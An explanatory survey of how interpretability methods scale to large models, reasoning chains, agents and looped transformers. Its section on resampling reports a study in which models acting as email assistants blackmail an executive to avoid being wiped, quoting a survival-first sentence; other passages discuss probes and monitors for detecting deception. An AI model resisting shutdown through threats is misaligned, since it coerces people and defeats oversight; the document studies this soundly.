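Testing $n$ components one at a time takes $n$ patching runs, testing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, and testing every subset takes $2^n$. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is 144, 10,296 and about $2\times10^{43}$ runs. So in a small model researchers can measure every pair of heads but only a tiny sample of the larger groups. Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt already form about $3.6\times10^{18}$ pairs.

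Each run also takes more computation in a larger model. Doubling a transformer's width doubles the neurons in each layer and roughly quadruples the weights, and the computation in a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Patching every neuron exactly then takes about eight times as much computation, because it needs twice as many runs and each takes about four times as much. Attribution patching takes only about four times as much, the same increase as for a single forward pass, because it needs the same few passes however many components there are.

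Cross-layer transcoders scale badly with depth. Because each feature writes to its own layer and every later one, a dictionary for an $L$-layer model needs

$$L+(L-1)+\dots+1=\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

blocks of decoder weights, against $L$ for separate per-layer transcoders. For 18 layers that is 171 blocks against 18, and for 80 layers it is 3,240 against 80.

Prompt length matters separately from model size. An attention head compares each position with itself and every earlier one, which makes $T(T+1)/2$ comparisons for $T$ tokens. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures on standard benchmarks, where average prompt length ranged from 54 tokens for an instruction-following test to 12,374 for an agent test. A prompt of the longer length has 229 times as many tokens as one of the shorter length but requires about 52,000 times as many comparisons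 per head. TransformerLens, a popular software library for interpretability research, sets a default limit of 2,048 tokens for the models used most in that study.

### Error of the estimates

Measurements don't show attribution patching getting steadily less accurate in larger models. On the IOI task, Zhang and Wang found nearly the same average error in GPT-2 small and in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters. But switching GPT-2 small to the greater-than task more than doubled its error. The error rose somewhat between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, so size may matter within a family.

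The formula for the error suggests why there is no simple trend. Its leading term depends on the size of the shift and the downstream curvature, and doesn't include the number of components. The gap between noising and denoising has no simple trend either. It varied widely between tasks within GPT-2 small alone.

A constant error rate produces more errors as the number of estimates grows. If 5% of estimates are badly wrong, that is about 7 of GPT-2 small's attention heads, which a researcher could check by hand, but 135 million of Chinchilla's neuron activations.

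### What a dictionary leaves unexplained

In principle, a larger dictionary can always reconstruct activations at least as well as a smaller one, because the extra features could go unused. Any improvement depends on what the smaller dictionary missed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

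That would be 3% of the features, but it doesn't follow that 97% of the model's activity is unexplained, since some features are active far more often than others. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there are exactly a billion features, that the $r$-th most common accounts for a share of the activity proportional to $1/r$, and that a dictionary finds the most common ones first. A dictionary with $m$ features then covers

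$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{m}1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10^9}1/r}$$

of the activity, which is 84% for 30 million features. Doubling the dictionary to 60 million only raises this to 87%, and halving the part left over would take nearly six times the original number. Each missing feature in this example is rare, which isn't much comfort to someone looking for rare behaviour.

Errors measured on different models are hard to compare. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the error of the one for the small 18-layer model, but the dictionaries also differed. Even a lower error wouldn't guarantee that the features matched the model's own steps, as Olah's absolute-value example showed.

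The same error rate matters more as the number of steps grows. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at every step of an attribution graph, the share of influence that researchers can trace falls from 73% over three steps to 35% over ten. To trace 73% over ten steps, they would need to cut the error at each step to about 3%. So a dictionary that is good enough for the Dallas question may be inadequate for a longer chain of reasoning in the same model.

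### The smallest circuit

Even a perfect set of measurements can make a poor explanation if it lists millions of components. Researchers therefore look for the smallest faithful circuit, meaning the smallest one with which the model still passes a chosen test after they ablate everything else. If they know nothing about which subsets will pass, they may have to try almost all of them.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to shorten the search, based on what it calls blocking sets. These are groups of components whose removal makes the rest of the model fail the test. Any faithful circuit has to contain at least one member of every blocking set. The algorithm works like this:

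1. Remove single components, then pairs, then triples and so on, and record which groups are blocking. Skip any group that contains a blocking set already on the list.
2. Find the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of each recorded group.
3. If this set passes the test, it is a smallest faithful circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, and the search moves on to larger groups.

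Under AND, each input is a blocking set by itself, so the smallest circuit needs both. Under OR, only the two inputs together form a blocking set, so the smallest circuit needs just one of them. A search that tested only single components would find no blocking set for OR.

For 144 heads, testing groups of up to three takes at most 497,784 tests, and including groups of four adds another 17 million. According to the paper, the number of subsets may be excessive in the worst case, but blocking sets are often small enough in practice. The second step is also a classic hard problem, minimum hitting set, for which no known method is fast in every case.

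The guarantee requires that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, but this can fail in real models. In GPT-2 small, corrupting all 144 heads did less damage on the IOI task (a drop of 3.68) than corrupting only the 26 in the known circuit (4.75). If the test allows a drop of up to 4, a "circuit" that keeps none of the heads passes, but adding the 118 heads outside the known circuit makes it fail.

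### Neurons instead of dictionary features

The size of a circuit also depends on the units it is made of. Most researchers moved from neurons to dictionaries because they thought neuron circuits would be large and unreadable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests the first half of this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, using subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". If $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb, a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ has a faithfulness of

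$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the result when every unit outside the circuit takes its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when all units do.

Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller. The first was to use the neurons' own activations, which shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100. Earlier studies had compared dictionaries with the MLP's outputs, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. The second was to replace Integrated Gradients, which took ten backward passes, with RelP, which takes one. RelP multiplies gradients by activations on a copy of the model that holds attention weights, normalisation and part of the neurons' nonlinearity fixed. With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and as sparse as circuits made of dictionary features.

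RelP can overlook neurons that matter because they change where a head attends, and attribution graphs can overlook them for the same reason. But the final tests ran on the original model, so such omissions would have lowered the measured faithfulness. There is also no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error.

Preserving everything a model does takes far more neurons than preserving performance on a narrow task such as agreement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss (its error at predicting text) by only 2.9%.

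That was one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept the same 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, which don't use experts:

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
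| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. Larger models are therefore sparser, but a full account of one token involves more neurons. People can accurately cite the falling share to argue that interpretability gets easier with scale, or the rising number to argue that it gets harder.

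The limit may exaggerate the growth somewhat. It allows a 2.9% rise relative to each model's own loss, and larger models usually have lower losses, so their limit is slightly stricter in absolute terms. The Qwen3.6 figure of 7.8% of active neurons leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that the same rule keeps about 18% when this expert is included.

The gap between 200 neurons and 286,000 comes mostly from what is being explained. Explaining why a model prefers "are" to "is" takes far fewer neurons than reproducing all its predictions about ordinary text.

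A short list of neurons is useful only if people can tell what each one does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that they usually can. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. According to Cammarata, some neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

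Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars, while a larger version had several for different kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, larger models would have more neurons to read, but each neuron would be no harder to read.

The percentage of neurons counted as interpretable depends heavily on the standard used. Cammarata says it varies with how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing". In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Comparing these two figures is more useful than comparing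 1.7% with 90%, which thezvi rejects as not like for like in *I Can See Everything*. However, the tools and the definition still changed between the two GPT-2 XL results. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids some of this argument by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In this Anthropic study, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong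 usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Tigges and colleagues test descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons are active. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Research agents wrote the descriptions, which matters because no team of people could describe millions of neurons by hand. They also say that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

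Even a complete list of neuron descriptions would leave out combinations. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda jokingly gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The problem is real, though, because 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

### Failures on realistic prompts

Most of these experiments use short prompts or average over ordinary text. Tan and colleagues tried something closer to what a developer would want, and asked why open models had made particular mistakes on four benchmarks. For each mistake they attributed the difference

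$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token})-\ell(\text{right token})$$

to the words of the prompt, where $\ell$ is a token's logit. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from $\Delta\ell$ and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the first. A positive score means that a word pushed the model towards the mistake.

Most failures did not reach that stage. Four language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. A failure also needed a replacement token that corrected the answer, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the replacement's by more than one.

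| Benchmark | Average prompt length (tokens) | Failures | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |
| GAIA2 (agents) | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |

That leaves about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. Many failures had no single wrong token with a clear replacement. This was a bigger obstacle than length, since the share for GAIA2 is only a little below that for IFEval, although GAIA2's failures came from a larger model.

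On three of the benchmarks, the word scores alone were enough to show a recognisable problem in most of the usable cases. Usually the model had given too little weight to something relevant. For instance, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma after a user had forbidden them, and the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against using one. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against the comma. People judged these patterns by eye, but masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough on average to change the model's choice, which gives the patterns some causal support.

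On MATH, a substantial fraction of the usable failures remained unexplained even after the researchers built attribution graphs. In one case, the model had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20}\approx 1.4$" and chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the mistake is presumably in the arithmetic. The graphs lacked the detail needed to explain this kind of error because the researchers had summed the entries of each hidden vector into one score to make long prompts computationally feasible.

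On the prompts where Qwen3-0.6B had failed, the 1.7B and 4B versions corrected most of the mistakes. Scores on the corrected prompts became more negative, including the scores for the instructions, but they hardly changed with model size on prompts that stayed wrong. Scores shifted similarly across training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, with the largest change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of its first fine-tuning stage.

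Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. That evidence is only suggestive.

The comparison began with mistakes by the smaller or earlier model, so some improvement was nearly certain. The scores also add up approximately to $\Delta\ell$, so a model that no longer prefers the wrong token will tend to have more negative scores, whatever the cause. Where the negative scores fall is better evidence, and the shift on the instructions is in the expected direction.

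### What partial coverage is worth

Researchers don't expect a complete explanation of a large model soon, so much of the disagreement is about how useful an incomplete one can be. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues against the usefulness of incomplete explanations in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak nonlinear connections, and that scientists don't usually study such systems part by part. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere.

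Hendrycks also argues that a large model can't be compressed into a short, accurate explanation. A model's weights can take up terabytes, but a person can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could explain the model accurately, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. A summary of the general pattern will omit edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks would rather start from patterns across many neurons and use them to monitor and control behaviour directly.

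This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour, as the 200-neuron circuit shows. The point about edge cases applies to both. Researchers found that circuit using sentences built from templates, and it may not cover unusual ones. Patterns across many neurons have the same problem, since they are also summaries.

Amodei's essay, by contrast, argues that success isn't all or nothing and that every advance makes problems easier to find. It describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise supports the claim that incomplete tools can help, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting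 most model problems by 2027.

Nanda thinks interpretability is useful as one layer of defence but unlikely to be highly reliable alone. Its value then depends on whether it catches problems that other checks miss. If two checks each miss 20% of problems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%, but if they always miss the same problems, the second check adds nothing. A probe that takes little compute could run on every conversation and pass suspicious cases to a slower check, such as a second model that reads the first model's written reasoning.

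On this view, finding evidence of a problem is much more informative than finding none. If a tool finds signs of deception, developers can test the finding in other ways. If it finds none, the relevant computation may be in the part of the model that the tool doesn't cover. Nobody knows whether explaining 90% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough to rule that out.

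## Computation that unfolds over many steps

A tool that fully explained one forward pass could still leave the model's behaviour unexplained. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, decides to delete a file and then writes the command. A complete explanation of the pass that produced "delete" would probably show only that the model was following a plan it had written in earlier passes.

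Explaining all 2,000 passes separately wouldn't be enough either, because an early choice of words can affect later passes in ways that don't appear in an explanation of the pass that made it. The software also usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. If there are just 20 points at which two continuations are equally likely, over a million texts are possible ($2^{20}$). Some of the context may also come from outside the model, such as a user's reply or a web page that a search tool returns, and the model's weights don't determine what that page contains.

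### Tracing influence through written reasoning

Suppose a prompt contains fact A, "The client lives in Dallas", and fact B, "The form goes to the state capital". The model writes an intermediate sentence, "The client is in Texas, so the form goes to the capital of Texas", and then answers "Austin". An attribution method assigns 0.1 of the answer to A, 0.1 to B and 0.8 to the intermediate sentence. It assigns 0.8 of the intermediate sentence to A and 0.2 to B.

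The direct scores of A and B are equal. Adding the influence that passes through the intermediate sentence gives

$$A:\;0.1+0.8\times0.8=0.74,\qquad B:\;0.1+0.8\times0.2=0.26 .$$

The answer depends almost three times as much on A as on B, and a method that scores only the prompt's direct influence would miss this.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) applies this calculation to whole responses. Its method, CAGE, uses any ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they sum to 1 for each sentence. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune attribution graphs for single prompts, but with sentences as the nodes.

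Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into multi-step maths questions and counted how many of the relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For example, the score of a method that removes sentences one at a time rose from 0.24 to 0.42 on the smallest Llama model. The highest score for any combination of method and model was 0.64.

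That test assumes a good explanation spreads credit fairly evenly over the sentences a person would consider relevant, so it partly measures plausibility. Walker and Ewetz also removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. CAGE did better in every comparison, though the average gains were smaller, at 16% on maths and 11% on two other datasets.

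CAGE's rules also discard negative scores. If one sentence pushes towards an answer with a score of 3 and another pushes against it with a score of −2, their shares become 1 and 0, and the graph no longer shows that the second sentence pushed against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results much worse, because positive and negative influences cancelled or grew along the paths. Multiplying shares assumes that influence is linear, so CAGE has the same trouble with AND and OR as the methods it builds on.

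### Resampling what comes next

A graph like this describes one text that the model happened to write. To find out what a sentence did, one can also cut the text off just before or after it, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the outcomes. This is called resampling, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study a blackmail scenario devised by Anthropic researchers. The model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their written reasoning (chain of thought) sometimes includes sentences that appear to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

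The researchers used four open reasoning models and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. They resampled 100 continuations for each sentence and had another model sort the responses into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. If $q$ gives the probabilities of these types when the sentence is present and $p$ gives them when the model writes something with a different meaning instead, the importance of the sentence is

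$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the outcome.

A model may express the same idea again a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted the attempts. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. This restriction mattered a lot because the simpler measure had given fairly similar scores to every kind of sentence.

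Self-preservation sentences took about one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a change in the chance of blackmail from 50% to 53% gives a value of about 0.002. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email the executive about the affair, had larger effects and were harder to remove.

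This is good evidence that the written statements about survival did little in this scenario, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". If either that instruction or the later sentence is enough to produce the behavior, removing only the sentence has no effect even though the motive matters. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and note that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

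### Edits that the model ignores or repairs

Researchers had often tested a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence they had written. Macar and colleagues compared this with a method in which the model generates candidate sentences at the same point and the researchers choose one with the intended meaning, such as doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or other contexts, barely changed the rate of blackmail. The model's own candidates had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail.

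The model's later passes depend on the tokens in the context, not on who put them there, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the surrounding text. The inserted sentences often read as out of place, and the model's later text either did not reflect them or soon overrode them.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured this kind of recovery on a large scale. They made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine open models, at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through. The changes included random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact. The models then continued eight times from each altered text, which made about 2.9 million chains in total.

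In most settings, most of the continuations still reached the correct answer for nearly every problem. The researchers had kept only problems that all nine models could solve, so recovery may be less reliable on harder ones. Recovery also took more reasoning, and noise or misleading text could more than triple its length. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which seem to help models notice mistakes.

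If editing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the original step may still have mattered, because the model may have reconstructed it. A study that records only final answers would miss this reconstruction.

The opposite problem is that an influence can be spread over so many steps that no single one seems responsible. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each found a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and added the first sentence of the chain of thought, then the first two sentences, and so on, resampling 100 answers each time.

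The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was copied. This copying resembles activation patching, with written sentences in place of activations, and the gradual rise shows that the hint affected the reasoning throughout. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. If 30 sentences each raise the rate of the wrong answer by 1.5 percentage points, together they raise it by 45. But with 100 samples, the standard error of a rate near 50% is 5 points, so the effect of any one sentence would be hard to distinguish from noise.

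### Judging importance by reading

Resampling takes so much computation that people usually just read the reasoning, or have a language model read it, and judge which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, checked such judgements against measurements. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from text $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same probability after it adds step $a$. The importance of the step is its **advantage**,

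$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

In one geometry solution, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested checking for an error. The earlier one had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The later one found a sign error in the position of a point and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

The main data came from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, run without their "thinking" mode. Each model answered 180 maths questions ten times, and the researchers resampled 50 continuations at every step. When two probabilities near 50% are each estimated from 50 samples, the standard error of their difference is 0.1, so noise could easily make a single step look important. The researchers therefore looked for lasting jumps in probability across the whole solution, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that its effect exceeded 0.1.

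Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. Large enough language models could pick out these steps from the text better than chance, but the best one scored only a ninth of the highest score that noise in the measurements allowed.

Training critics to find the consequential step helped much more on solutions with wrong answers than on those with right ones. On a scale where chance is about 0.02 and measurement noise limits the score to roughly 0.6, the trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong solutions and only 0.065 to 0.10 on right ones. Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. Larger critics did hardly any better, so the text may not contain much information about which step is consequential.

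But a low advantage doesn't mean a step was unnecessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that can evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning. Every step then has $V=Q=1$ and an advantage of zero, but the model may still have to work out each part of the expression. Advantage measures whether writing a step changed the likely outcome, so a step the model was certain to take has an advantage of zero.

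With thinking mode on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. The model may effectively be solving more problems before it begins to write, as Du and colleagues interpret the result, or it may be finding the solution more reliably while writing. Both readings are possible because the probability at the first step comes from letting the model reason its way to an answer.

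### The cost of resampling

Resampling 50 continuations at each step of a 100-step solution takes 5,000 continuations, and a 600-step chain takes 30,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. Macar and colleagues consider their method more suitable for studying behaviour afterwards than for monitoring it in real time. In a study of how a model assessed job applicants, they resampled only once from each sentence to reduce the number of samples per text, and averaged over similar sentences from 500 chains per résumé and name. The averages showed, for example, that describing an applicant as overqualified pushed the model towards "no", but this approach doesn't reliably estimate the effect of any one sentence.

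Rare outcomes are harder to estimate by resampling. If none of 100 continuations contains blackmail, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. Resampling also can't identify the internal components that produced an effect.

It also doesn't show exactly which later sentences an earlier one influenced, because everything after the cut changes at once. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore keeps the original text and scores how much each sentence influenced each later one, using a causal model fitted to the results of interventions on earlier sentences. This is better for tracing how a particular conclusion arose, but it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

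### Conversations and agents

Tools that examine a model's internals produce too much output to interpret when researchers apply them to every token. If a sparse autoencoder has 100 active features per token, a 500-token reply has 50,000 feature activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to summarise a whole conversation turn by averaging the residual stream over its tokens and training a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct that average. The reply then has about 100 active features in total.

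They tried this on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the turn-averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for identifying a turn among ten (74%, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often include specific words from the text.

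Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. A judge's preference is also weak evidence of whether the model used the features. Averaging activations over a turn discards their order. If a model's activations were $+1$ in the first half of a turn and $-1$ in the second, the average would be 0, as it would be if the halves were swapped. This could hide whether the model changed its conclusion during the turn, which researchers often want to know.

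An agent adds more steps because it runs a language model repeatedly and lets the model use tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent does later. For example, an agent might open a document that doesn't answer the question but mentions a name, then search for that name and find the answer in another document. The model's final pass may draw almost entirely on that second document.

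*Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures such effects in agents that search for information. It deletes one of the ten documents returned by a search, keeps everything before that point identical, and replays the rest of the run. Repeating this for every document and every search shows which documents changed the outcome. Its main finding is that a document's usefulness when judged on its own doesn't predict its causal usefulness over several steps.

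Replaying a run from a given step can mislead when later steps involve chance. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, but only the third affects the outcome, and the agent gets it right half the time. If a run fails and a researcher resamples from any one of the three decisions, half of the new runs succeed, so all three decisions look equally responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes a rule based on the point at which the run becomes committed to an outcome. Measuring where the probability of success changes also works in this example, because it falls from 50% to zero at the third decision. For steps that interact, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values, though these have the same ambiguity for steps as for words.

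These methods explain a run in terms of its steps and don't examine what happened inside the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders and probes to read a model's activations before each action and predict whether the model needs a tool and how risky the next action is. These predictions could warn a developer in time to stop an action, but the readings are separate and don't show how one action led to the next.

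There is little evidence on whether agents' failures can be explained through their internal components, and it isn't encouraging. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that hallucinated elements of web pages. The computation was spread over many components, and intervening on those identified by the analysis fixed at most 8.9% of cases. The part of the input responsible for the hallucination also varied from case to case.

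Activation patching is especially hard to use on agents because it needs two closely matched runs. Once two runs open different pages, their later prompts differ, so there is no natural activation to swap in. Researchers can still study each decision separately, but connecting explanations of the model's internal computation across hundreds of actions remains largely untested.

### Loops inside the network

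Some models also take many steps before they write anything. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. If $h_t$ is the residual stream after $t$ rounds and $F$ is the block, then

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}),\qquad t=1,\dots,T.$$

In a looped transformer, a block of 4 layers that runs 8 times does as much computation as 32 separate layers, with about an eighth of the weights. Other models use **latent reasoning**, which feeds the final hidden vector at one position back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. Looped transformers are often described as latent reasoners too. Both kinds of model may carry out a long computation without producing any written reasoning to read or resample.

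Gradients become less reliable over many rounds because the slopes multiply. If $h$ is a single number, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dh_T}{dh_0}=F'(h_{T-1})\,F'(h_{T-2})\cdots F'(h_0).$$

A slope of 0.8 in every round gives a total slope of $0.8^{20}\approx0.01$ after 20 rounds, while a slope of 1.2 gives $1.2^{20}\approx38$. A small change in the strength of each round can therefore make an early activation seem either irrelevant or very important. A real hidden state has many dimensions and can shrink in some directions while growing in others.

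Even when the slope of 38 is correct, it can give a very wrong estimate. Take $F(h)=\tanh(1.2h)$, which has a slope of 1.2 at zero but levels off at 1. If $h_0$ changes from 0 to 0.1, attribution patching from zero predicts a final change of $0.1\times38=3.8$, but running the loop 20 times gives a change of about 0.65.

This matters for interpreting a method that Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, developed. They wanted to know how much each training example influenced each round of a loop. Their starting point is TracIn, an existing method that compares the loss gradients of a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also reduces the loss on $z'$. Because every round uses the same weights, the gradient for the test example is a sum of one part $\phi_t$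 per round. The influence on round $t$ is therefore

$$I_t(z,z')=\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla\ell(w_k;z)\cdot\phi_t(w_k;z'),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $w_k$ are the weights saved at point $k$ of training and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. These scores add up exactly to the TracIn score for the looped block. Splitting it up can reveal effects that cancel. For example, contributions of $+5$ from early rounds and $-4.9$ from late ones give a total of only 0.1.

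In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, influence on maths problems grew almost geometrically from round to round, and the last round usually supplied at least half of it, however many rounds the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its rounds. But multiplying gradients across rounds could produce the same pattern without a counter. If each round halves the gradient as it passes back from the output, the last round gets about half the total, the one before it a quarter, and so on, whatever the number of rounds. The early rounds could still be essential. Kaissis and colleagues also note that the influence scores don't establish what would happen if a training example were removed.

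### Reading the intermediate steps

It is easier to find out what each round computes when the task has known intermediate results. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a path around a cycle of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the links in random order, for instance that 3 leads to 11 and 11 leads to 6. The model must then work out which node it will reach after a given number of hops.

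In a looped model that ran four layers for eight rounds, probes could read the nodes one after another, at roughly one hop per round. A model that ran eight layers for four rounds fitted several hops into each round. In an ordinary 32-layer network that had learned the same task, probes on four-hop problems could read none of the nodes after the starting point in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. So two models can give the same answers on the same task and need quite different explanations.

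To check whether the looped model used these nodes, the researchers ran it on a second prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. They copied the state at the answer position from the second run into the first and let the loop finish. On six-hop problems, two of the three trained models always gave the second run's answer when the state was copied after round two. This is strong evidence, because the models still had most of the path to follow. The third model did so only when the state was copied after round six, by which time it could already have contained the final answer.

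The models had at most 26 million parameters and were trained on every path length in a task with one correct node per hop, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language. When the second prompt used a different cycle, the copied state combined correctly with the first prompt's links in only one of five trained models.

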